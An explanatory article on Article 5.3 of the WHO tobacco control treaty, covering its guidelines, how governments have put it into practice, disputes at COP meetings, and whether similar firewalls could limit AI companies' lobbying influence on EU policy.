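# Article 5.3 of the tobacco control treaty as a model for limiting AI companies' influence on policy

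## What Article 5.3 and its guidelines require

Article 5.3 is one sentence in the World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) that requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the interests of the tobacco industry. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the treaty in May 2003, and it took effect on 27 February 2005. In 2008 the treaty's member governments adopted guidelines on how officials should carry out Article 5.3, including whom they may meet, what they should refuse and what they should publish.

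The treaty has 183 Parties (states or regional organisations that have joined), which represent more than 90% of the world's population, according to its secretariat at WHO. The last country to join was Malawi in 2023. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, signed on 10 May 2004 but has not ratified, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of national legislation. It has therefore never taken on the Article 5.3 obligation, even for tobacco.

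People outside public health have become interested in the rule because they fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. During the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the campaigner Bram Vranken argued in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) that Big Tech's lobbying must end, just as Big Tobacco was eventually "excluded from lobbying public health officials". In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) look to tobacco scholarship for binding rules on contact between government and industry. They are concerned with the handful of firms that develop and widely deploy large AI models, including both established Big Tech companies and newer ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic. How well the precedent fits these firms depends first on what the tobacco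 rule requires of officials, and excluding lobbyists is only part of that.

### Why the negotiators wanted it

In a 2001 resolution, the World Health Assembly cited a committee of experts on tobacco companies' internal documents and stated that the industry "has operated for years with the express intention of subverting" the work of governments and WHO on tobacco.

Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* traces the industry's efforts to influence the treaty to 1997, two years before negotiations opened, when Philip Morris International commissioned two white papers from the consultancy Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin. The consultants thought derailing the treaty was unrealistic but believed the company could shape its wording by working through governments with tobacco interests and through other international agencies. Philip Morris then tried to get WHO accreditation for industry-aligned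 NGOs so that they could present the industry's positions at the negotiations. Manufacturers also cultivated friendly governments, including those of Japan and Malawi.

Kathy Mulvey, a campaigner with Corporate Accountability International, wrote in *A life-saving precedent* (2010) that negotiators included Article 5.3 because they expected the companies to fight every measure in the treaty, from advertising bans to warning labels. Mulvey was an advocate, but the treaty's preamble supports her account. In the text WHO (2003) put before the Assembly, the Parties recognise that they must watch for industry attempts to "undermine or subvert" their work on tobacco.

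### The binding sentence

Article 5.3 requires parties to act to protect their public health policies on tobacco control from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry, both when setting those policies and when carrying them out.

The word "shall" in Article 5.3 creates a legal duty, and "act to protect" means that governments must take action, not merely refrain from favouring cigarette companies. The article doesn't list specific actions, such as banning meetings or publishing minutes. The closing phrase, "in accordance with national law", means that each government acts through its own legal system and within its limits. A country whose constitution protects political donations, or whose statutes require ministries to consult affected businesses, must design its safeguards to comply with those rules.

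The treaty defines the tobacco industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers of tobacco products. This leaves out growers, trade associations, hired lobbyists and research institutes that depend on tobacco money. The Parties addressed this gap in the 2008 guidelines, which cover, "as appropriate", organisations and individuals that work to further the industry's interests.

Governments have since defined the tobacco industry in their own ways. Denmark, Iceland and Norway share a guide for officials, and one of its chapters, the Norwegian government's *Who is the tobacco industry?*, adds growers and representative associations to the treaty's definition. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, in its *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry*, updated in February 2025, includes any trade body with tobacco industry participation or funding. The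 department acknowledges that such ties are hard to spot. It recommends checking names on the Tobacco Tactics website, but warns that an entry there does not by itself prove a conflict of interest.

### What legal weight the guidelines have

The Conference of the Parties (COP), the treaty's decision-making meeting, adopted the guidelines unanimously in Durban in November 2008. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* uses softer wording than the treaty. It nearly always uses "should", and Parties are "encouraged" to follow the recommendations as far as their national law allows.

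The guidelines still carry some legal weight. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) bases this on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. It argues that Parties must therefore take the guidelines into account when they work out what the FCTC requires. This is an advocacy group's reading, but the British government's is similar, since the DHSC tells officials that the guidelines express the Parties' consolidated view of how to meet their obligations properly. The Parties also kept the option of negotiating a protocol, a further binding agreement, on Article 5.3. They have not used it, and the only FCTC protocol so far deals with illicit trade.

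Even specialists sometimes confuse Article 5.3 with its guidelines. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) says that Article 5.3 recognises a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, but those words are in the guidelines. An AI treaty that copied only the binding sentence of Article 5.3 would contain neither that declaration nor any rule about meetings.

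### Four principles

The guidelines start from four principles:

1. There is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health policy.
2. Governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry or with anyone furthering its interests.
3. Governments should require the same accountability and transparency of the industry, and the information they need to apply the guidelines.
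4. Because its products are lethal, the industry should get no incentives to set up or run its business.

The claim of irreconcilable conflict is based on the product itself. Science has shown that tobacco is addictive, causes disease and death, and brings social harms, including deeper poverty. The treaty defines tobacco control as a set of strategies to improve health by "eliminating or reducing" consumption and exposure to smoke. Such a policy succeeds when people buy less tobacco, which reduces cigarette companies' income. In ordinary conflicts of interest, the regulator and the firm can compromise, because the firm can make money selling the safer product the regulator wants. The Parties concluded that no such compromise is possible with tobacco, and that governments should therefore shield their policies from the industry "to the greatest extent possible".

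That argument depends entirely on the product and on the goal of reducing its use. But the two demands for openness would make sense for almost any regulated industry, whether or not its products are lethal.

### Eight recommendations

In practice, officials work from the recommendations.

1. **Raise awareness.** Officials should inform the public and every branch of government about the harm tobacco does and about the industry's methods of interference, including its use of front groups that act for it openly or covertly.

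2. **Limit interactions and make them transparent.** Officials should deal with the industry only when, and to the extent, "strictly necessary" to regulate it and its products. They should hold any necessary meeting in public where possible, or else release the records, and should correct any impression that the two sides are partners.

3. **Reject partnerships and non-binding agreements.** This covers voluntary codes that companies offer in place of enforceable law, and industry involvement in youth or public education programmes. Officials should also turn down any tobacco bill or policy that the industry has drafted or helped to draft, along with offers of assistance.

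4. **Avoid conflicts of interest.** Officials should declare and sell direct interests in tobacco companies and refuse their gifts, payments and services. Anyone who has worked on tobacco policy should tell their institution if they plan to take an industry job within a set period after leaving. Applicants for such posts should declare past industry work, and consultants and contractors come under the same conflict-of-interest policy as staff. Governments should keep industry employees off every committee or advisory group that sets tobacco or health policy, and out of their delegations to the COP.

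5. **Require accurate information.** Companies should report regularly on production, market share, revenue and marketing, and also on lobbying, philanthropy and political contributions. Governments should require lobbyists and affiliated organisations to register or disclose themselves, penalise false information and give the public access to what they collect, with protection for trade secrets.

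6. **Denormalise "socially responsible" activities.** Officials should neither endorse nor join a tobacco company's charitable work, and public bodies should refuse its contributions unless they come from a legal settlement or a legal requirement. The Parties regarded such work as marketing, or as a way into policymaking.

7. **Give no preferential treatment.** Governments should grant the industry no incentives, privileges or tax exemptions. Those without a state tobacco company should not invest in the business.

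8. **Treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other.** A government that owns a cigarette maker should separate the people who manage it from the people who set tobacco policy, and should leave the company's representatives at home when it sends a delegation to the COP.

### Exclusion, limited contact and disclosure

Article 5.3 allows some contact between governments and tobacco companies, though many people believe it bans all of it. In the introduction to the Nordic guide, the Norwegian government notes that the guide is not meant to prevent "legitimate and necessary engagement" for the purpose of regulating the industry. British officials may, for instance, explain the technical details of new packaging rules to manufacturers. Governments also need some contact with companies to collect figures from them on production and lobbying.

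The guidelines combine three measures that debates about AI companies often merge. *Exclusion* means that companies have no seat where officials draft or decide policy, specifically on committees, advisory groups and COP delegations and in the drafting of laws. *Limited contact*, the general rule for dealings on tobacco policy, means that officials meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it. *Disclosure* means that governments make meetings, funding and interests public, which does not itself restrict access. The guidelines nearly always pair disclosure with a limit. The exception is political donations, which a Party may either prohibit or require companies to disclose in full.

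The weak point is the phrase "strictly necessary", which the Parties never defined. A study of Ethiopia, *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*, found officials unsure how to reconcile Article 5.3 with duties to consult stakeholders, a word the guidelines do not address. It recommends helping agencies identify which interactions make up the necessary minimum. *Heated tobacco products* takes the strictest position, that any Party that accepts the industry as a stakeholder in addressing the tobacco epidemic is in breach. That goes further than the text, which rules out the industry as a partner but does not prohibit reading its reply to a public consultation.

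Governments also differ in how they interpret Article 5.3. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?* compared six European countries and found that those where health groups dominated policy tended to read the article strictly, while those where the industry dominated treated it mostly as a matter of transparency. The pattern had exceptions in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the study cannot show whether the strict reading or the strong health lobby came first. In Finland and Ireland, companies could comment on proposed laws, but the study's interviewees reported no negotiation afterwards. A few added that the industry sometimes made useful points about implementation.

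### A worked example: the tax meeting and the draft bill

Suppose a cigarette maker writes to a finance ministry to ask for a meeting with the minister about next year's tobacco tax, and attaches a draft bill.

Article 5.3 applies to finance ministries as well as health departments. Its guidelines cover every branch of government that can affect tobacco control, and the treaty lists tax among the measures for reducing demand. HMRC, the British tax authority, has its own Article 5.3 guidance for this reason.

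The next request is for a meeting with a minister about the tax rate. *Limiting interactions with the tobacco industry*, the Norwegian government's chapter on contact in the Nordic guide, advises officials to ask for the topics in advance so that they can judge whether a meeting is strictly necessary. As a main rule, it does not regard meetings with politicians as necessary, because they "will automatically deal with policy issues". Under that rule, the minister would decline. Outside formal consultations, HMRC also bars meetings that seek to influence tax policy. Health Canada (2025) lists meetings on policy direction as a "red light", which officials should refuse by citing Article 5.3.

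If a tobacco company sends a ministry a draft bill, the ministry refuses it whatever its merits. The Norwegian government's *Rejecting partnerships with the tobacco industry* counts the industry's help with writing tobacco legislation as an inappropriate partnership, even when officials didn't request it or pay for it. Under British practice, the ministry would also publish the company's letter and its own reply.

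If the ministry opens a formal consultation on the design of the tax, the company can still respond like anyone else. HMRC permits this as long as the process is structured and open to all appropriate stakeholders. The British health department wants respondents to declare any links to the industry or funding from it, which lets officials know whose argument they are reading.

Suppose the ministry then changes how it collects the duty, and its staff need to explain the new procedure to manufacturers. A meeting is now necessary, and technical staff should hold it. Under the Nordic safeguards, more than one official attends, everyone keeps to the agenda, and the minutes record who was there, what they discussed, what they decided and what happens next. There are no side meetings or lunches. Irish officials work under similar advice, which extends to diplomatic missions. The Irish Times' *Irish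 diplomats were warned about ‘approaches’ from Big Tobacco* (2026) reported that staff in Brussels had received guidance on how to turn down tobacco companies' requests for meetings.

Last, the ministry publishes a record of the contact. This step depends on careful record-keeping. HMRC (2025), for example, had to reissue its list of officials' meetings with tobacco stakeholders for April to June 2025 because it had mistakenly left out a meeting on 9 May.

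## How the rule has worked in tobacco control

Most governments have carried out Article 5.3 only in part, and often only in their health ministries. The *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) reports that twenty years after the treaty took effect, its Parties still named industry interference as the main challenge to their work on tobacco. The rule bars tobacco companies from the treaty's meetings, but some national delegations have defended the industry's interests there.

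### What governments have done

The most thorough count of national measures is more than ten years old. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked 155 Parties against 24 of the guidelines' 34 specific recommendations, using the Parties' reports to the treaty secretariat together with laws, codes of conduct and other public documents. They found that by January 2015 the Parties had carried out 16% of the recommendations reviewed, and only eight Parties had acted on more than half.

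Much of that 16% came from general laws on conflicts of interest, political funding and lobbying that countries had passed for reasons other than the treaty. Thirty-one Parties already had such laws but reported that they had done nothing under Article 5.3. Rules written specifically for tobacco usually covered health officials and seldom mentioned third parties acting for the companies. About a dozen countries had formal rules against accepting the industry's help with legislation, for example, but only two explicitly included ministries other than health. This leaves a large gap, because finance ministries set tobacco taxes. Norway's finance ministry was using the industry's information on smuggling to help set tax levels, despite doubts about its accuracy.

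The 16% is a rough figure. It may be too high because Fooks and colleagues gave full credit for recommendations that governments had only partly carried out. But they also relied on documents and probably missed unwritten practices, which would make the figure too low. They emailed 104 governments for more detail and received 15 replies.

*Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) drew on 115 interviews with officials, health advocates and others in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, which had all adopted measures under Article 5.3. Health officials knew the rule and could explain the reason for it. Officials in trade, finance and customs mostly agreed that the industry's interests conflicted with public health, but they often didn't know about the rule or didn't think it applied to their work. One remembered a notice from the health department about not interacting with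 the industry, but not its details. Another rejected the idea behind the rule, saying that "talking to someone is not interference."

Officials also lacked practical guidance. All three countries told them to avoid unnecessary contact, but only India had formal guidelines on which contact was necessary. Because Ralston and colleagues chose countries that had already acted on Article 5.3, officials elsewhere may know even less about it.

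### The Interference Index

The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index is more recent and broader, but it depends on the judgement of campaigners. In each country, a civil society group uses public information to answer a standard questionnaire. In New Zealand, the Cancer Society does this, according to PHCC, a public health centre there. The questionnaire has 20 questions on topics such as the industry's role in policy development, unnecessary contact, transparency and conflicts of interest (Global Tobacco Index, 2025). A higher score means more interference.

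The latest edition, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), covers 100 countries, most of them for the period from April 2023 to March 2025. Of the 90 countries that updated an earlier report, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Eighteen governments made progress by adopting new measures or carrying out existing ones, and Peru became the ninth country to include Article 5.3 in its tobacco control law.

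The rankings should be read with some caution. New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of the country's smokefree generation laws among the main reasons. Lobbying may have contributed to that repeal, but a government can also drop a policy because it disagrees with it. A good score can also mean that scorers found little public information. Ethiopia had the sixth-best score in 2025, although officials outside its health sector knew little about the rule when Ralston and colleagues interviewed them in 2019.

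The individual cases in the index are more informative than the rankings, and many involve parliaments. In Slovenia, members of parliament proposed a three-year delay to standardised cigarette packaging and copied the industry lobbyists' written justifications into the bill's explanatory notes. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted in parliament that tobacco and vape companies had successfully lobbied against a ban on sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. Uganda's tobacco law includes Article 5.3, yet in April 2025 a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco's local company and several allied groups to comment on tobacco taxes.

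WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026), published in March by the treaty's Knowledge Hub on industry interference, concludes that Article 5.3 is weakest when governments confine it to the health sector. It also identifies parliaments as the industry's most persistent route for influencing policy. In the Netherlands, ministries have formal protocols for dealing with the industry, but members of parliament still dispute how the rule applies. Peru made faster progress once its law turned Article 5.3 into a duty for the whole government. The synthesis uses only six interviews, all with tobacco control advocates, but the two larger studies found the same weakness outside health ministries.

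### Whether the rule has reduced smoking

None of this research shows whether Article 5.3 itself has reduced smoking. Fooks and colleagues counted rules, Ralston and colleagues asked officials what they knew, and the index scores interference. The rule's effect on smoking would be hard to isolate, because a government willing to turn tobacco companies away is probably also more willing to raise taxes and ban advertising.

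The three countries with the worst scores in the 2025 index, the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, are all outside the treaty. Membership may restrain the industry, or countries where the industry is powerful may be less likely to join, so comparing members with non-members doesn't show whether Article 5.3 works. The case for the rule is therefore indirect. Tobacco companies have a long record of weakening measures that reduce smoking, so limiting their influence should help those measures pass.

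### Who may attend the treaty's meetings

At COP8 in Geneva in 2018, the Parties tightened the rules for their own meetings. When a government names its delegates, it must now state that it has observed Article 5.3 and kept in mind the recommendations against sending anyone from the tobacco industry, including state-owned companies. A declaration of interest, a signed statement of any ties to the industry, is optional for governments, according to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference* (2019). The COP's elected officers (the Bureau) must file declarations, and observers, journalists and members of the public go through screening.

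Campaigners sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. Corporate Accountability's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025) says the Parties decided to "require themselves" to submit the forms. Some governments wanted a mandatory rule in 2018, according to Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*. Stella Bialous, a tobacco control researcher, told Devex that a voluntary rule was easier to agree on because the COP usually decides by consensus and has to respect each country's sovereign rights.

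Organisations that want to observe the COP face firmer limits. The COP refuses any that have accepted tobacco industry funding, have a vested interest in the industry or are affiliated with it, and the Bureau also checks for commercial interests in e-cigarettes. Before COP11, the Bureau recommended accepting three applicants and rejecting seven, according to WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025). The document doesn't give a reason for each rejection, and the rejected groups don't necessarily have industry ties, because applicants can also be rejected for other reasons, such as working in only one country.

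Journalists must supply a letter from their editor, a copy of their passport and three recent articles, according to WHO FCTC's *Information for media*. The secretariat has reason to check, since Corporate Accountability says tobacco representatives registered as journalists to get into COP8.

These checks do much less to control whom governments listen to or send as delegates. Italy's delegation to COP6 in 2014 included Carlo Sacchetto, who had a history of representing pro-tobacco interests, according to Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP*. Before COP11, the Honduran government met British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Philip Morris's local subsidiary. On its website, the government gave the purpose as "coordinating the country's position", as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*.

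### The Philippine delegation at COP10

The best-documented case is the Philippines, which grows tobacco and makes cigarettes for export. In 2022 it relaxed its rules on vapes and heated tobacco, which companies promote as less risky than cigarettes. The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025) used documents from a Philippine Senate inquiry to show how the government prepared for COP10, held in Panama City in February 2024.

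One of the main disputes in Panama was over the regulation of what tobacco products contain and emit. The Parties had failed for two decades to complete their guidelines on this, and most of them wanted a committee of health experts to help. Other governments preferred a working group. Countries would nominate its members, who wouldn't need scientific expertise. Supporters of the expert committee feared that the industry would infiltrate such a group.

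The Philippine health department initially supported the expert committee, but the agriculture department and Mark Llandro Mendoza, who headed the president's legislative liaison office, objected. Mendoza argued that the committee would exclude tobacco-growing countries, and he wanted the trade department, not the health department, to lead for the Philippines on any working group. According to the documents, the delegation could not support "any measure" that would hurt growers or the industry economically.

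In Panama, the delegation proposed what it called a compromise, in which the experts would report to a group of country representatives instead of the full COP. The secretariat called this "highly unusual and unprecedented", and a lawyer for the conference warned that a few countries could control the expertise that reached everyone else. The debate lasted four days. The chair described support for the original committee as "overwhelming", but the Philippines, Jordan, Malawi, Zimbabwe, Guatemala and others blocked consensus, and the COP postponed the decision. The Philippine delegation also opposed new guidelines on tobacco advertising until the last minute.

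Two months later, Philip Morris International opened a $150 million heated tobacco factory in the Philippines. The first lady and the agriculture secretary attended the opening. Senator Pia Cayetano, who heads the committee that investigated the delegation, called its conduct "a great embarrassment". The committee had drafted a report by May 2025 but had set no date for publishing it. Rodante Marcoleta, a legislator in the delegation, defended its position. He said that national policy requires the state to balance health against the interests of tobacco farmers and businesses, and that tobacco taxes pay for health programmes.

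The documents show officials protecting the industry's economic interests, but not a company dictating the delegation's position. Some personal ties existed. The chairman of Philip Morris's Philippine affiliate had been a principal sponsor at the 2010 wedding of a daughter of Deogracias Victor Savellano, the agriculture undersecretary who helped shape the position. A declaration of interest might reveal such a connection. But it would do little about an official who has no such ties and believes the country needs its tobacco industry, and the government would still choose which ministry leads.

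### COP11 and "harm reduction"

Harm reduction here means encouraging people who would otherwise smoke to switch to nicotine products that may be less dangerous, such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Several Parties asked to discuss it at COP11 in Geneva in November 2025. The Bureau combined their requests into one agenda item, on protecting policy in light of the industry's "narrative" on harm reduction. In its report for the item, WHO FCTC's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025), the secretariat reminded governments of their duties under Article 5.3. It accused the industry and its allies of using unproven health claims to sell new products and avoid regulation.

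The Parties then considered two competing drafts. Brazil's encouraged them to take further measures against nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis's was closer to the industry's arguments, according to *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025). After many hours of debate without consensus, they postponed the item to COP12, in Yerevan in 2027. None of the 14 decisions listed in *Decisions* (WHO FCTC, 2025) deals specifically with Article 5.3 or harm reduction, so the 2008 guidelines remain unchanged.

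Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, told Sassmannshausen that the make-up of the delegations was "a bit out of control". Martin Cullip, a harm-reduction advocate with long-standing links to the tobacco industry, called postponement "the best we could expect" in Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage*. When a meeting decides by consensus, opponents of new restrictions only need a few governments to keep disagreeing until time runs out.

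### Objections and replies

Tobacco companies complain that the guidelines marginalise lawful businesses. A British American Tobacco spokesperson told The Examination that regulation works best with transparent input from "all interested and informed stakeholders", and added that the treaty doesn't ban engagement with governments. The treaty does allow some contact, but public health researchers reply that the companies' input is often unreliable. Fooks and colleagues describe industry submissions to consultations as misleading and difficult for officials to untangle. That is a good reason to check what companies submit, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear about practical matters that only a manufacturer knows.

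Written consultations also have problems. Reports in 2026 described coordinated and AI-generated responses to an EU consultation on tobacco, which could make it harder for officials to judge how many people really hold a view.

Farmers' groups also object to their exclusion. Before COP11, the Federation of All India Farmers Associations said that growers had become "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". Health campaigners answer that some such groups represent manufacturers, and Tobacco Tactics describes the International Tobacco Growers' Association as a front group that the major cigarette companies set up and run. Farmers still have a stake in the outcome, and governments can hear them at home. In September 2025, for instance, the industry association SindiTabaco argued at a meeting of Brazil's national commission on the treaty that tobacco supports 138,000 Brazilian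 farmers.

Harm-reduction advocates complain instead that the COP meets in private and excludes people who use the products it wants to restrict. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates says that it has no industry funding and that governments misuse Article 5.3 against independent consumer groups. Tobacco Tactics has traced tobacco money to several other groups that make similar complaints, including the World Vapers' Alliance. But it acknowledges that some harm-reduction advocates have no documented industry links, so the funding evidence doesn't answer their complaints.

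The COP is also more open than its critics suggest, but only partly. The secretariat offered webcasts of COP11 and published a daily journal, but WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 6* (2025) shows that it restricted documents issued during the session to Parties and accredited observers. A consumer group without accreditation could therefore follow the proceedings but not read the drafts under negotiation.

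New products also raise a question about the guidelines' first principle, that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Philip Morris International now earns more from its heated tobacco brand, IQOS, than from Marlboro, according to The Examination. If switching to these products greatly reduces the harm to smokers, the company could profit from improving public health. But The Examination also reports that the industry has funded most of the published research on heated tobacco, and that the US Food and Drug Administration says IQOS is "not safe". The treaty also commits governments to reducing nicotine addiction, while a company that sells nicotine would still have an interest in keeping its customers addicted.

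Finally, some Parties own tobacco companies. China's state monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker, and in the 2025 index China and the Philippines had the worst scores for industry interference in policy development. The guidelines' recommendations on state-owned companies do not address the state's own income from cigarettes. WHO's 2026 synthesis found that in Thailand and Iran, the state's economic ties to tobacco create conflicts that transparency alone cannot resolve. Ethiopia wrote parts of the guidelines into law in 2019, while it was negotiating with Japan Tobacco International to privatise its tobacco monopoly. But a government that sells its tobacco company keeps collecting tobacco taxes, so its finance ministry may still worry about falling sales.

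## The case for similar limits on AI companies

The proposals to treat AI companies like tobacco companies are much less detailed than the 2008 guidelines. They leave open which officials the limits would bind and which meetings would still count as necessary. A limited search found no draft AI treaty or bill with a clause modelled on Article 5.3. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, which argues for a framework convention on AI, the same type of treaty as the FCTC, reports that few people have worked on the design of AI treaties.

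### What the proposals ask for

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, has made the comparison with tobacco most directly, but not always in the same terms. In 2023 it said Big Tech's lobbying "must come to an end", which reads like a call for exclusion. Vranken more cautiously proposed something closer to limited contact in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, writing that it was time to "restrict" the companies from lobbying the EU in their own interests when the public interest is at stake.

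The group's current demands are more specific. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which the German campaign group produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, calls for three changes:

- "lobby firewalls" to protect digital rights from Big Tech, and climate and environmental policy from polluters
- an end to privileged access for industry, with a proper hearing for civil society
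- a legally binding lobby register, with penalties for inaccurate entries

The two groups' precedent for a firewall is the EU's commitment to protect its decisions from tobacco lobbying, though they don't define the term. In *EU Commission inaction re tobacco industry interference* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory pressed the European Commission to extend its health department's approach to other departments. In *Protecting EU health policy from tobacco lobbying*, O'Reilly (2024) argued as European Ombudsman that the Commission should minimise its meetings with the tobacco industry, publicise them and take full minutes. A firewall of this kind combines limited contact with disclosure.

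The register is purely a disclosure measure. Ending privileged access requires equal treatment, which officials could provide by meeting more civil society groups rather than fewer companies.

It is also unclear whom a firewall against "Big Tech" would cover. Vranken described OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups in partnership with the technology giants, so a rule written for the giants might not cover two of the most important AI developers.

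Birhane and colleagues include both companies in their definition of "Big AI", but they ask for less. Their call for binding rules on contact draws on a 2025 presentation by the tobacco researcher Kelley Lee, who also wanted public and private interests kept apart. They don't mention Article 5.3 or the FCTC. In their own conclusion, they suggest forms of disclosure, namely more transparency in rule-making and declarations of conflicts of interest in regulatory processes and at academic conferences.

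### Whether companies profit from weak rules

The argument for limits beyond disclosure is that AI companies profit from weak rules and have better access to officials than other groups do, and that disclosure has not corrected this imbalance.

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from what companies ask for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen parts of the AI Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with the industry's lobbying papers. Trade associations had asked the Commission to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground, which doesn't require consent. The Commission proposed a new article to that effect. Developers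 would gain from this change, because they need large amounts of data and asking for consent is slow and expensive.

Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission's draft instead lets them refuse when a person abuses the right. The two groups attribute the weaker rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers. The Commission also had its own reasons to deregulate, since its adviser Mario Draghi had singled out data protection and the AI Act in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. The comparison shows that companies wanted many of these changes, but not that their lobbying caused them.

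The conflict of interest is also narrower than in tobacco control, because one stated purpose of the AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI.

### Who gets access

The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which based them on budgets that organisations declare in the EU's transparency register. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined 2025 spending of these three companies, Amazon and Google at more than €35 million.

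These sums cover the whole digital industry and every issue it lobbies on, so they overstate what AI companies spend on AI rules. But AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The 2026 lobby league's figure is lower, at €73 million, but it covers only the 23 biggest spenders in the sector, whose declared spending has risen by 58% since 2020.

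Meeting records are better evidence of access than budgets are. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Vranken. For members of the European Parliament, the share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–22.

Industry dominates meetings on other subjects too. LobbyControl cites figures from the news outlet Table.Media on meetings held by commissioners' cabinets, their teams of personal advisers. In 2025, companies and business associations accounted for 69% of these meetings across all topics and NGOs for 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. This supports the complaint about unequal access, but it is as much an argument for changing the EU's lobbying rules in general as for singling out AI companies.

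The Commission also invites companies to give their views. Before it published the Digital Omnibus, it held five "reality checks", workshops at which it asks practitioners how rules work in practice. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The Commission has a reason to invite companies, since they have to comply with the rules. But people wrongly refused a loan by an AI system also know how the rules work in practice, and a workshop for practitioners is unlikely to include them.

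### From access to influence

A company can meet officials many times and still fail to persuade them. Birhane and colleagues tried to document influence more systematically by listing 27 mechanisms of capture, which they drew from earlier research, campaigners' reports and ten months of weekly discussions. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, private meetings and the "revolving door" between public office and industry jobs. Others are much broader, such as hyping a technology or disregarding existing law.

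Two researchers then independently read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five came from the team's collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the AI Act. The team counted 249 instances and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

Birhane and colleagues make clear that the count does not measure effects on regulation. It also depends heavily on judgement. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on.

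The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Private lobbying rarely makes the news, so the lower figure doesn't show that little lobbying took place. The study is therefore better evidence of what journalists report than of how often companies influence officials.

Many of the instances also fall outside a rule like Article 5.3. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, including disputed or unlawful uses of copyrighted work and personal data. Limits on meetings would do little to prevent this, so regulators would have to enforce existing laws.

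Research funding is a less direct route to influence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, had already compared Big Tech's funding of universities with Big Tobacco's. Birhane and colleagues draw on this work to argue that sponsorship makes companies look socially responsible, affects which research gets done and helps them find academics who may be useful to them. They list FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, among the events Big Tech has sponsored. FAccT accepted their own paper in 2026, so sponsorship does not keep every critic out, but its effect on which questions researchers choose to ask would be harder to detect.

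### Why disclosure may not be enough

The EU already has a lobby register and publishes records of many officials' meetings. Journalists and campaigners used this information to calculate the figures above, but disclosure has not reduced the imbalance. Industry's spending has grown, and NGOs' share of meetings has fallen.

But the EU has not fully tried disclosure. LobbyControl complains that the register is not legally binding and has too few staff to check entries. Among 189 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million, it found at least 16 whose figures seemed implausibly high, and it suspects others of declaring too little. According to The Good Lobby, reality checks are exempt from the Commission's standard transparency rules, although business made up an average of 79% of participants in the 22 workshops it describes. These gaps are a good argument for the binding register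 that campaigners want, but they don't yet prove that such a register would fail and that officials must also limit contact.

A firewall would face some of the same problems, because it also relies on officials to record whom they meet. The Examination's *European Parliament calls for investigation into undisclosed meetings* (2026) reported that EU officials had held at least six undisclosed meetings with the tobacco industry, despite the treaty. LobbyControl itself calls the EU's tobacco safeguards "very imperfectly implemented".

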